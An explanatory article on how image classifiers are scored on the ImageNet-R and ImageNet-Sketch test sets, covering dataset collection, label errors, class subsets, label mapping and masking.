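# Scoring classifiers on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: class subsets, label mapping and masking

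## What the two test sets measure

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are test sets for image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, embroidery and other depictions, usually called renditions. A rendition is any depiction of an object other than an ordinary photograph of it, so a photograph of a plush lobster counts as a rendition of a lobster. Researchers use the two sets to measure how much of its accuracy on ordinary photographs a classifier keeps when objects look different but a person would still recognise them.

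*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, and *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R. Both test sets use object classes from ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, so a classifier trained on ImageNet can be tested on either one without further training.

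### ImageNet-1K

In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to collect images for the concepts in WordNet, an English database that groups synonyms into sets, one per concept, and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. A husky, for example, is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammal. They entered the synonyms into image search engines and collected the results. Only about one in ten search results shows the intended concept, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare each image with the concept's definition and vote on whether it showed the object. Images for "Burmese cat" needed more votes than images for "cat".

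Every WordNet concept has an ID made up of the letter n (for noun) and eight digits. The ID for goldfish is n01443537. ImageNet uses these IDs as folder names, so in practice an image's label is the name of its folder.

Nearly everybody who uses ImageNet trains and tests on ImageNet-1K, a subset of 1,000 classes that the organisers of an annual recognition contest chose. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 per class, and 50,000 validation photographs, with 50 per class. The organisers keep the labels of the 100,000 test photographs hidden, so researchers usually measure accuracy on the validation set. The list of classes has not changed since 2012. No class is an ancestor of another in the WordNet hierarchy, so the list cannot include both "dog" and "beagle". Coverage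 is still uneven, since 120 of the 1,000 classes are breeds of dog.

ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", according to Hendrycks and colleagues, who cite Deng (2012), *Large Scale Visual Recognition*, for the wording. A network trained on ImageNet-1K has therefore seen hundreds of photographs of each object and should have seen hardly any drawings of it. Some renditions were included anyway. The "triceratops" class contains many, probably because there are no photographs of living triceratops.

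### Logits and top-1 accuracy

A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K ends in 1,000 outputs, one for each class, in a fixed order. Given an image, it computes a raw score for every output. This score is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{1000}$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image's three highest logits are 9, 8 and 5, and all the others are far lower. Softmax turns these three into probabilities of roughly 72%, 27% and 1%. It never changes the order of the classes, because the exponential of a larger number is larger and every class has the same denominator. The classifier's top prediction is therefore the class with the highest logit, and finding it doesn't require computing the probabilities. The classifier has no output for "none of these", so it still ranks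 one of its 1,000 classes first when a picture shows something outside them.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is the labelled class. Some tables instead report the error rate, which is 100% minus the accuracy, so it helps to check which one a table contains. Hendrycks and colleagues report errors. Their figure for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer baseline network, is 63.9% on ImageNet-R, which means an accuracy of 36.1%. Wang and colleagues report both top-1 accuracy and top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the labelled class is among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes. On ImageNet-Sketch, AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, scored 12.0% top-1 and about twice that, 24.8%, top-5 from the same predictions.

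The contest organisers preferred the top-5 measure because each photograph has one label but may show several things. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, a classifier cannot determine which of the two to name, so Russakovsky and colleagues let it name up to five things.

Accuracy also measures only agreement with the labels, and some labels are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found only five mistakes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, had an expert check four classes of weasel-like animals and found far more errors. The labels were right for 68% of the "mink" images, 44% of "weasel", 32% of "polecat", and 2% of "black-footed ferret", or one validation photograph out of fifty. These classes are unusually bad. Part of the reason is probably that the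 original workers had to confirm or reject one proposed label without seeing the rival classes. A person who sees a ferret and is asked whether it is a black-footed ferret will tend to click yes.

### Distribution shift

A classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training images, including features that have little to do with the objects. Wang and colleagues give the example of tortoises and sea turtles. A person might tell them apart by the shell or the feet, but a classifier can often do it from the background, because people photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land. As long as the test photographs come from the same sort of source, this shortcut keeps working, and the accuracy doesn't show that the classifier relies on it.

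Distribution shift occurs when the test images differ in kind from the training images. The shift can be slight, as when Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs in 2019, following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% across a wide range of networks, though a later analysis attributed most of the drop to statistical bias in how they had built the new set. Renditions are a deliberate and far larger shift. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92.1% of ordinary validation photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, but 36.1% of the renditions.

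This is a fair test because a drawing of a lighthouse should still be labelled a lighthouse, and people have little trouble recognising it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 1988 psychology experiment in which people recognised line drawings as quickly and accurately as photographs, and they add that chimpanzees can recognise shapes in line drawings too.

Both groups suspected that classifiers misclassify renditions because they rely more on texture, such as fur or scales, than on shape. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had found this reliance in 2019 in convolutional networks (then the standard design for image classifiers) trained on ImageNet. A pencil sketch keeps an animal's outline but loses most of its surface texture, so a classifier that relies on texture should do badly on it. Wang and colleagues found some mistakes that suggest this. AlexNet classified a drawing of an Afghan hound as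 a mop, with 74% confidence, and a stethoscope as a hook. But these are hand-picked cases, and their explanation is a conjecture. Hendrycks and colleagues have more systematic evidence. They trained ResNet-50 on images distorted in various ways, many of which scramble texture, and its error on ImageNet-R fell from 63.9% to 53.2%. They count this in favour of the texture explanation. The result fits, but cartoons also differ from photographs in colour, background and proportions, and the distortions may have helped with any of these. A low score on either test set shows that a classifier handles renditions badly, but doesn't by itself show that texture is the cause.

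### The two sets side by side

| | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2020 |
| Authors | Wang and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Images | about 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Classes | 1,000 (all of ImageNet-1K) | 200 (a subset of ImageNet-1K) |
| Images per class | about 50 | 150 on average |
| Image source | Google image search | mainly Flickr, plus drawings from ImageNet-Sketch |
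| Styles | black-and-white sketches | paintings, cartoons, origami, sculptures, toys, tattoos, video-game images and others |
| Chance accuracy | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Each image is labeled by the object it shows, regardless of style. A toy goldfish and a tattoo of a goldfish both have the label "goldfish", and identifying the style doesn't raise a classifier's score.

ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so high accuracy on both sets is not independent evidence that a network recognizes line drawings well.

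Chance accuracy, the accuracy of uniform random guessing, is 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has 1,000 classes. On ImageNet-R, which has 200, it is also 0.1% if the guesses are spread over all 1,000 outputs of a classifier. Masking, which means ignoring the 800 outputs for classes outside ImageNet-R, raises it to 0.5%. Published scores are so far above both figures that chance accuracy hardly matters, but the difference in the number of possible answers does. ResNet-50's 36.1% on ImageNet-R and AlexNet's 12.0% on ImageNet-Sketch don't show that sketches are three times as hard, because the networks and image styles differ and ImageNet-Sketch has five times as many classes.

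### One cartoon cat

ImageNet-R might include a cartoon of an orange cat with dark stripes in the folder for "tabby". Suppose a classifier's three highest logits for this image are 9 for "tiger cat", 8 for "tabby" and 5 for "comic book", all of which are ImageNet-1K classes. (The numbers are invented.) Should its top prediction count as correct?

That depends first on whether the label is correct. WordNet defines a tabby as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black" and a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat". Taken literally, these definitions make the cartoon a tiger cat, but in everyday English a tiger cat is a kind of tabby, so both names fit. The distinction is no clearer in photographs. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to written class names, on the training photographs of both classes. It assigned 76.4% of the "tabby" photographs to "tabby".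 Of the "tiger cat" photographs, it assigned 57.2% to "tabby", 23.8% to "tiger" and only 6.9% to "tiger cat". Most of those it assigned to "tiger" seem to be photographs of tigers. If the photographs of the two classes are this hard to tell apart, a classifier trained on them can hardly be expected to separate the cartoons.

The scoring program must match each class folder to one of the classifier's outputs. "Tabby" has a different position among the 200 classes of ImageNet-R than among the classifier's 1,000 outputs, so a program that mixes up the two positions will mark correct predictions wrong.

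Suppose an ImageNet-R image is labeled "tabby", and a classifier ranks "tiger cat" first and "tabby" second. The prediction is wrong under top-1 accuracy but correct under top-5. ImageNet-R has a "tabby" class but no "tiger cat" class, so masking the 800 absent classes removes "tiger cat" and moves "tabby" into first place. The same logits then count as a correct top-1 prediction.

The picture might also show the cat asleep on a computer keyboard, which is another ImageNet-1K class. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15 to 21% of the ImageNet-1K validation photographs contain objects from more than one class, and they suggest accepting the label of any object in the image. The ImageNet-R team tried to remove such images, but a scorer still needs a rule for any that remain.

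Finally, the model might not have 1,000 outputs. Many newer models answer in words, and the natural word for this picture is "cat". That is enough to identify the answer among the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, where "tabby" is the only domestic cat. But with all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, "cat" could equally mean "tiger cat", so the scorer has to decide whether to count it as correct.

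## Collecting and filtering the images

Every image in ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R is labelled according to the search query that found it. Wang and colleagues searched Google for drawings, and Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly Flickr, a photo-sharing site. In both cases, people then deleted the results that didn't fit. An image is therefore mislabelled if the query returned the wrong thing and nobody noticed.

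Both teams collected their images rather than making them by altering photographs. *OpenworldAUC* (2025), a paper on adapting trained models to new classes, wrongly describes ImageNet-Sketch as the result of "converting the original images into sketch-like representations" and ImageNet-R as images that "have been altered". Some other test sets do consist of altered photographs. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) uses one of them, Stylized ImageNet, in which artistic filters destroy the texture of ImageNet's validation photographs. A filtered photograph still has the outline and proportions of the real object, whereas someone who draws a goldfish from scratch can change those too.

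### Drawings from Google

Wang and colleagues wanted a set of sketches with the same classes and roughly the same size as the ImageNet-1K validation set. The sketch collections they knew of were much narrower, with 7, 125 and 345 classes. Their procedure was:

1. Search Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, for example "sketch of goldfish", with the colour filter set to "black and white".
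2. Take 100 results for each class.
3. Delete by hand the irrelevant images and the images that show a similar but different class.
4. If fewer than 50 images remain, add flipped and rotated copies.

With 1,000 classes, this means somebody looked through about 100,000 pictures. Wang and colleagues don't report who did it, how many people looked at each picture, or how many pictures they deleted. Their query and cleaning scripts are on GitHub, but running them again is unlikely to return the same images, because Google's results change.

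Some class names are poor search terms because they have more than one meaning. The class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet-Sketch* contains "crane" twice, once for the bird and once for the machine. In ImageNet, "kite" means the bird of prey, "drake" means a male duck, "boxer" means a dog, and "admiral" means a butterfly. A search for "sketch of kite" probably returns mostly toy kites. Manual cleaning can remove the wrong pictures if the cleaner knows which meaning ImageNet intends, but it may leave very few of the original 100. There seem to be no published figures on how well the cleaning worked for these classes.

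Hendrycks and colleagues, who reused many of the drawings, call the "pirate ship" class "incorrectly collected" and took nothing from it. They don't explain what was wrong. The full ImageNet name of the class is "pirate, pirate ship", so my best guess is that a query for "sketch of pirate" returned drawings of pirates instead of ships. Even if every drawing in the class is wrong, a classifier that recognises pirate ships perfectly loses only about 0.1 percentage points overall, because the class is about a thousandth of the set. Its accuracy on the "pirate ship" class alone would be meaningless.

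Classes with nearly the same name cause another problem. ImageNet-1K has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". Google presumably returns many of the same drawings for both names in each pair. If a drawing ends up in both folders, a classifier will give it the same answer twice and be right at most once, so no classifier can score above 50% on such drawings.

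Other classes have clearly different names but look almost the same. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet-1K validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. One photograph was labelled as a Saharan horned viper, but they traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and confirmed that it showed a sidewinder. Both snakes are ImageNet-1K classes, so ImageNet-Sketch needs about 50 black-and-white drawings of each, and whoever sorted them was probably not a snake expert. For many such drawings, the search query may be the only evidence for the label. *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches* (2022) instead merges ImageNet classes into a smaller list based on shape.

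### Flipped and rotated copies

Wang and colleagues don't report how many copies they added or to which classes. The copies must be concentrated in the classes where the search worked badly, since only those fell short of 50 images.

Each copy counts as a separate test image. Many training procedures mirror photographs at random, so a network trained that way will usually give a drawing and its mirror image the same answer, and the drawing in effect counts double. This makes the accuracy noisier without pushing it in any particular direction. Take a class with 25 drawings and 25 mirrored copies, and a classifier that gets half of them right. Fifty independent drawings would give a standard error of

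$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 7 \text{ percentage points}$$

but with only 25 independent drawings it is 10 points. Over the whole set the standard error would be about 0.3 points even if half of all the images were copies, so mirrored drawings matter mostly to people who report accuracies for single classes.

Rotated copies are a bit worse because they probably lower the score. ImageNet contains few photographs of lighthouses lying on their side, so a classifier will probably do worse on a rotated lighthouse than on the upright one. The size of the drop depends on the rotation angles, which are also unreported.

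### 50,000 or 50,889 drawings?

Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 images, with 50 per class. Their GitHub page and the Hugging Face dataset card give the same figures. But TensorFlow's dataset catalogue and *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) both list 50,889 images. The TensorFlow page also lists 50 images for each of the 1000 ImageNet classes, which contradicts its total because that would make only 50,000.

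The original results are enough to check this. Wang and colleagues compared AlexNet with PAR, a version of AlexNet that they had trained to rely less on small patches of an image. Both networks got the same 5,025 drawings right. AlexNet got another 1,098 right that PAR missed, and PAR got another 1,617 right that AlexNet missed. Dividing each network's correct answers by its accuracy gives the number of images:

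| Network | Correct answers | Reported accuracy | Implied number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6,123 | 12.04% | 50,835 to 50,876 |
| PAR | 6,642 | 13.06% | 50,839 to 50,877 |

The ranges allow for the rounding of the accuracies. On exactly 50,000 images, AlexNet's accuracy would have been 12.25%. So the test set had close to 50,900 images from the start, and 50,000 looks like a round number that people kept copying. (The ranges stop about a dozen images short of 50,889. Perhaps the accuracies were averages over batches, or the released files differ slightly from the ones used in the experiment.)

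A scoring program should count the images instead of relying on the documented total. If it tests 50,889 images but divides by 50,000, it reports a true accuracy of 60.0% as 61.1%. The Hugging Face card also lists the images as a "train" split, although ImageNet-Sketch is a test set. The dataset takes only its class list from ImageNet. Its labels come from the Google queries and the manual cleaning, although the card describes the annotations as inherited from ImageNet.

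### Renditions from Flickr

For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues combined class names with words for styles and materials, as in their example "lighthouse cartoon". The other style words include "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "plush object", "tattoo" and "video game". Flickr was the main source. The official description, which survives in Ecosyste.ms' *ImageNet-R(endition) and DeepAugment*, also lists "deviantart" among the styles, so some of the images probably came from DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work.

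Mechanical Turk workers then went through the results for each query and selected the images that were renditions of the class. They used a modified version of the interface for ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' set of new photographs. Graduate students then checked the labels of the selected images and removed images that contained more than one class. As with ImageNet-Sketch, there are no figures for how many images each round of checking removed or how often people disagreed.

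Two rounds by different people should catch more mistakes than one. The students also checked for images with multiple labels, which the ImageNet-Sketch procedure did not do. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, AlexNet classified a drawing labelled "red wine" as "goblet". They count this as a mistake but point out that part of the image is part of a goblet. Removing such images raises the accuracy of every model that makes this kind of mistake, so the students' check probably made ImageNet-R a little easier.

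Nobody seems to have filtered the images by size. In a copy on Hugging Face, the widths range from 19 pixels to about 7,020. Many classifiers take an input of 224 by 224 pixels, so a scoring program must enlarge the narrowest image about twelvefold, which blurs it. Enough images this small would lower every classifier's score for reasons unrelated to renditions.

### Uneven classes and styles

ImageNet-R has 150 images per class on average, but the classes aren't equal in size. The Hugging Face copy lists roughly 80 Afghan hounds first, then porcupines. If the images are sorted by class, Afghan hounds have little more than half the average. Hendrycks and colleagues don't publish per-class counts, but anyone who downloads the dataset can count the files in each folder.

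Uneven class sizes matter because top-1 accuracy is an average over images, so a class with 300 images has four times the influence of a class with 75. In an invented example, a classifier gets 80% of 300 pizza images and 20% of 75 gas mask images right. Its accuracy over all 375 images is 68%, but the average of its two class accuracies is 50%. Either is reasonable to report, as long as a comparison uses the same one for every model. The choice hardly matters on ImageNet-Sketch if its classes all have close to 50 images.

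The mixture of styles has the same effect, and it is harder to reconstruct. *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of training tasks for models that answer questions about images, includes a task of naming the style of an ImageNet-R image. The task has 15 style labels, from "videogame" and "sticker" to "misc", but doesn't include the number of images in each style. A model that is good at cartoons and bad at embroidery will score higher or lower on ImageNet-R depending on how many images of each there are. A two-point difference between models could come from one common style, and the overall accuracy would not show this.

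### Drawings that appear in both sets

The two test sets overlap in "sketch", one of the 15 styles. Hendrycks and colleagues added the ImageNet-Sketch drawings to ImageNet-R, except for horizontally mirrored duplicates, completely black images, and the whole "pirate ship" class. "Pirate ship" is still one of the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, so its images must come from somewhere else.

The black images show that the original cleaning missed some bad images, since no person would accept a black rectangle as a sketch. Some of them may be black lines on a transparent background, which turn entirely black if a program fills in the background with black. A classifier can label such an image correctly only by luck, and in ImageNet-Sketch its errors on these images still lower its score. Rotated copies are not on the list of exceptions, so some of them may be in ImageNet-R.

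Hendrycks and colleagues don't say how many drawings ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share. Neither does *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a thesis that gives the same account of the collection, including the exceptions. The upper limit is roughly 10,100 drawings, since ImageNet-R has 199 classes other than "pirate ship" and ImageNet-Sketch has about 50.9 drawings per class. That would be a third of ImageNet-R and a fifth of ImageNet-Sketch. The real number is lower because Hendrycks and colleagues left out the duplicates and black images.

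An exact count would not be hard. For a test set that reused ImageNet photographs, Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, matched 5,646 images to their originals by comparing 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails within each class. The same method should work for drawings, and it could also find near-duplicates within each set, such as one popular drawing that Google returned from several websites. Kisel and colleagues list duplicate images among the flaws of ImageNet-1K, but there seems to be no such audit of ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R.

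*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R. This is a fair description of the styles, since sketches are one kind of rendition, but not of the images, because at least 800 of ImageNet-Sketch's classes are not in ImageNet-R.

Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 9 points on the shared drawings and doesn't change it on any other image. With the maximum overlap, accuracy would rise by about 3 points on ImageNet-R and 1.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, and both gains would come from the same drawings. Leaving the shared drawings out of one set would avoid counting them twice.

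### The ResNet-50 filter that never was

The TensorFlow catalogue has a worse error on its ImageNet-R page. According to that page, the collection involved "keeping only those images that ResNet-50 models fail to correctly classify". If this were true, it would change the meaning of every published score.

ImageNet-R can't have been filtered to remove images that ResNet-50 classifies correctly. ResNet-50 gets 36.1% of the dataset right, or about 10,800 images, and such a filter would have removed nearly all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues report no such filter, and there is none in the official description either.

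The catalogue's sentence about ResNet-50 does fit ImageNet-A, a set of difficult ordinary photographs that Hendrycks had built earlier with a partly overlapping team. Guo explains that they collected images from the web, kept the ones that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, and then had people select clear pictures of single objects. ResNet-50 scores 2.2% on ImageNet-A, which is consistent with this filtering. The catalogue's sentence starts with a lower-case "by" and has no subject, so it is probably left over from a description of ImageNet-A.

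Keeping only the images that ResNet-50 misclassifies would have made ResNet-50 useless as a baseline for ImageNet-R. It would score close to zero by construction, and almost any other network would look like an improvement, including one that is no better overall.

The filter would also have collected mislabelled images, because a classifier that recognises such an image correctly is marked wrong, and the image then passes. Guo measured this effect on the ImageNet-1K validation set, using new labels from Volkov and colleagues. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, 28% of those that one ResNet-50 got wrong, and 61% of those that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Anyone who believes the catalogue would therefore have good reason to expect many bad labels in ImageNet-R, but without the filter that reason no longer applies.

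### How many labels are wrong

Nobody has properly measured the share of wrong labels in either test set. That would require people to relabel the images, or a random sample of them, without relying on the existing labels. According to Guo, no such relabelling exists for ImageNet-Sketch, and there doesn't seem to be one for ImageNet-R.

The evidence on label errors in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch is indirect. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the labels in the ImageNet-1K validation set are wrong, and they argue that its problems carry over to the test sets derived from it, including these two. For the derived sets, they relied on cases where two strong models agree, which gives only a lower bound on the error rate. This bound can be quite loose. For ImageNet-A it was 5.8%, while a human annotator working for Guo found wrong labels on 10% of the images the annotator could decide.

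The only figure for wrong labels among sketches comes from the test set ImageNet-Hard. Taesiri and colleagues built it in 2023 from seven ImageNet-style datasets, keeping the images that CLIP, a model of the same kind as OpenCLIP, misclassified in all 324 differently zoomed crops. They knew this would also collect images with bad labels, so they had annotators review 3,133 suspicious images and removed 2,280 of them (*ImageNet-Hard*, 2023). Guo then had one annotator label 200 of the remaining images from sources other than ImageNet, without seeing any model's predictions. The annotator could decide on a label for 143 of them. Among the sketches, 34% had a wrong label.

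This figure rests on one person's judgement of a small sample, and the sample contains only sketches that CLIP failed on, where wrong labels are more common, so it should not be quoted as the error rate of ImageNet-Sketch. Guo found that 32% of the photographs in ImageNet-Hard had no correct label, about three times the rate in the full validation set. If the selection had the same effect on sketches, roughly 12% of ImageNet-Sketch would be mislabelled. But CLIP may fail on a larger share of sketches than of photographs, in which case the selection was less strict, the errors are less concentrated, and the true rate is higher than 12%.

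ImageNet-A is probably the most similar dataset to ImageNet-R that has a measured error rate. It also has 200 classes and images that people checked by hand. Its error rate is 10%, with a confidence interval of 5 to 16%, and the annotator couldn't decide on 60 of the 200 images. ImageNet-R went through a different process and contains different kinds of images, so its error rate could easily be half or twice that of ImageNet-A.

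Strong AI models can't yet check the labels well enough to replace human annotators. Guo used two recent models as judges and counted an image as mislabelled if both flagged it. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of the wrong labels that the human annotator had found, or 7%. On ImageNet-Hard's sketches and other non-ImageNet images, they found 65%. Because their success varies this much between sets, the models need a sample of human labels for calibration, and producing those labels is most of the work.

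### What wrong labels do to a score

Let $e$ be the share of images with a wrong label, $a$ the classifier's accuracy on the correctly labelled images, and $b$ the share of mislabelled images on which it happens to agree with the wrong label. The measured accuracy is then

$$A = (1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and every classifier agrees with 5% of those. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% scores 81.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 40% scores 36.5%. The better classifier loses 8.5 points and the worse one loses 3.5, so the difference between them shrinks from 50 points to 45. Wrong labels hardly mattered when models were scoring 12% on ImageNet-Sketch, but they may account for half of the errors of a model that scores between 80% and 90%.

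The value of $b$ can be high because classifiers can learn the same mistakes that the labels contain. Guo rescored the best of 103 models on the photographs in ImageNet-Hard, accepting only the classes that people had found in each image. The model gained credit for 26% of its former errors but lost credit for 13% of its former successes, where it had matched labels for objects that weren't in the image. These changes nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. None of the ten best models moved more than two places in the ranking.

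That is reassuring for comparisons between similar models, but less so for comparisons between different kinds of models. When Volkov and colleagues scored models with their new labels for the ImageNet-1K validation set, networks trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2 points, while multimodal language models, which take a picture as input and answer in words, gained 5 to 6. The difference may be partly because the ImageNet networks were trained on the same kind of faulty labels. Part of the gain also comes from accepting any of several objects in a picture as correct. If the labels of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have similar faults, current scores on them understate the accuracy of multimodal models more than that of ordinary classifiers.

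## Choosing 200 classes and deciding what each label covers

Many of the doubtful labels in ImageNet-Sketch come from classes that look alike. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided some of this trouble in ImageNet-R by keeping only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. They give four reasons:

- A few classes, such as "triceratops", already have many renditions in ImageNet. A classifier has trained on those, so testing it on more of them would involve little distribution shift.
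- With a well-chosen subset, the classifier's mistakes are "egregious".
- Renditions of some objects are much easier to find than others. Lots of people paint strawberries, and hardly anybody paints radiators.
- Annotators would struggle to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier, so including both breeds would produce wrong labels.

The published class list does omit "triceratops" and both terriers, but it gives less support to the other reasons for the choice.

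### Egregious mistakes

The idea comes from ImageNet-A, an earlier set of difficult photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) argue that confusing two breeds of terrier reveals less about a classifier's faults than mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They also left out rare classes ("snow leopard"), classes that had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"), and classes that are often in the background ("valley").

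ImageNet-R follows this approach with a different list, which does include "snow leopard". That seems sensible, since illustrators, unlike photographers, don't need to find a snow leopard to depict one.

A classifier can label a drawing of a husky as a malamute unless the scorer masks the 800 classes outside the subset. This trivial mistake lowers the score as much as labeling the husky a candle.

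Even with masking, some of the remaining mistakes are not egregious. ImageNet-R includes both the whippet and the Italian greyhound, which looks much like a small whippet, and both the toy poodle and the standard poodle, which differ mainly in size. A cartoon of a dog on a blank background doesn't show how big the dog is, so these pairs are arguably harder to tell apart than the Norwich and Norfolk terriers. A careful drawing can show that the Norwich has upright ears and the Norfolk has folded ones.

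The effect on the score is small. Four classes are 2% of the list, so if all classes were the same size, a classifier that had to guess within each pair would lose about one percentage point.

### Classes that people like to draw

The published list of ImageNet-R classes contains 112 animal classes and 88 others. ImageNet-1K has 398 animal classes and 602 others, so ImageNet-R kept 28% of the animal classes and 15% of the rest. Animals make up 56% of ImageNet-R's classes, compared with 40% of ImageNet-1K's.

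More surprisingly, dog breeds also make up a larger share of ImageNet-R than of ImageNet-1K, with 31 of its 200 classes (15.5%) compared with about 12%, even though the subset was supposed to spare annotators from telling terriers apart. The breeds it includes are mostly distinctive ones, such as the pug, the dalmatian and the Afghan hound.

Keeping the classes that people often draw probably makes the test easier. Artists tend to draw things with a recognisable shape, and popular subjects have conventional forms. Almost every cartoon strawberry is red and heart-shaped, with seeds and a green top. Radiators have no conventional form, so a drawing of one could easily be mistaken for a grille or a fence. Popular subjects also help models trained on images from the web, because their training data is more likely to include paintings of strawberries than of radiators.

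Results on photographs give some evidence that the 200 classes are easier. ResNet-50 has an error rate of 23.9% on the full ImageNet-1K validation set and 7.9% on the photographs of the 200 classes. But masking also lowers the error by reducing the number of possible answers, and this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of easier classes.

ImageNet-Sketch would allow a cleaner test, because it has drawings of all 1,000 classes. One could leave all 1,000 outputs active and compare a classifier's accuracy on drawings of the 200 ImageNet-R classes with its accuracy on the rest. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison like this. Until there is one, an ImageNet-R score is best read as accuracy on things that people like to draw, which may overestimate accuracy on renditions of ImageNet objects in general.

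### Missing neighbours and broad names

Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* lists the full names of all 1,000 classes. Comparing them with the ImageNet-R list shows which similar classes ImageNet-R leaves out. It also shows that Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes use a broader everyday name for a narrow ImageNet class. The WordNet IDs show which class they mean.

| Name in ImageNet-R | ImageNet-1K class | Similar ImageNet-1K classes left out |
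|---|---|---|
| tabby cat | tabby | tiger cat, Persian cat, Siamese cat, Egyptian cat |
| husky | Siberian husky | Eskimo dog, malamute |
| duck | drake | red-breasted merganser |
| lobster | American lobster | spiny lobster, crayfish |
| newt | common newt | eft (a young newt living on land) |
| scarf | stole | feather boa |
| cobra | Indian cobra | 16 other snakes |
| leopard | leopard | jaguar |
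| Pembroke Welsh corgi | Pembroke | Cardigan |
| electric guitar | electric guitar | acoustic guitar |

"Husky" is the most awkward name in the table because it could refer to two ImageNet-1K classes. ImageNet-R uses the ID n02110185, which is the Siberian husky, but ImageNet-1K also has a class named "Eskimo dog, husky" (n02109961). Anyone matching the lists by name instead of ID could easily pick the wrong class. The images are ambiguous too. If the Flickr query was something like "husky cartoon", it would have returned cartoons of any husky, and nobody can tell which of the two classes a cartoon with a grey back and a white face belongs to.

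"Duck" covers female ducks, ducklings and bath toys, which "drake" excludes. The mismatch probably does little harm because the only other duck in ImageNet-1K is the red-breasted merganser. It has a thin bill and a ragged crest, so "drake" is still the best label for nearly any cartoon duck.

"Scarf" is a worse match for its ImageNet class, "stole". A stole is a wide scarf that women wear around their shoulders, and a classifier trained on photographs of stoles may not assign that class to a striped scarf on a cartoon snowman. Masking can't fix this because it only removes other classes.

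Broad ImageNet-R names matter most when they also cover objects that have their own ImageNet class. A drawing of a spiny lobster fits the ImageNet-R name "lobster", and if the annotators accepted it, a classifier that correctly answers "spiny lobster" gets no credit. Other differences in the names are harmless because they are synonyms, such as ImageNet's "ice bear" for polar bear and "hog" for pig.

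Some of the 800 ImageNet-1K classes missing from ImageNet-R, such as "teddy bear", "piggy bank" and "comic book", describe the rendition better than they describe its subject. A plush polar bear is arguably a teddy bear, and a ceramic pig with a slot in its back is certainly a piggy bank. Without masking, these answers count as mistakes. "Mobile phone" has a similar problem, because a drawing of a phone is often just a rectangle with a screen, which also fits ImageNet-1K's "iPod" quite well.

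### Dog breeds in black and white

ImageNet-Sketch kept all 1,000 classes, so it avoids the selection effect and includes all of these near neighbours. Roughly 6,000 of its drawings are meant to show particular dog breeds. Without colour, a classifier has to distinguish the Siberian husky from the Eskimo dog and the malamute, and the toy poodle from the miniature and standard poodles.

A drawing without colour is harder to label when ImageNet-1K has similar classes that differ in colour. It has the red fox, grey fox, Arctic fox and kit fox, for example, and a black-and-white drawing removes much of what distinguishes them. Losing colour matters less when there are no similar classes. The Granny Smith is a green apple, but ImageNet-1K has no other variety of apple, so any drawing of an apple should get that label. "Black swan" is similar, because there is no white swan class.

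For a sketch recognition test called Im4Sketch, *Edge Augmentation for Large-Scale Sketch Recognition without Sketches* reduced ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 690 by merging those that people would draw the same way. The procedure used WordNet and the class names to find candidates, and a person then looked at the images and decided which to merge. Indian and African elephants became "elephant", laptops and notebooks became one class, and the American black bear and the polar bear became another.

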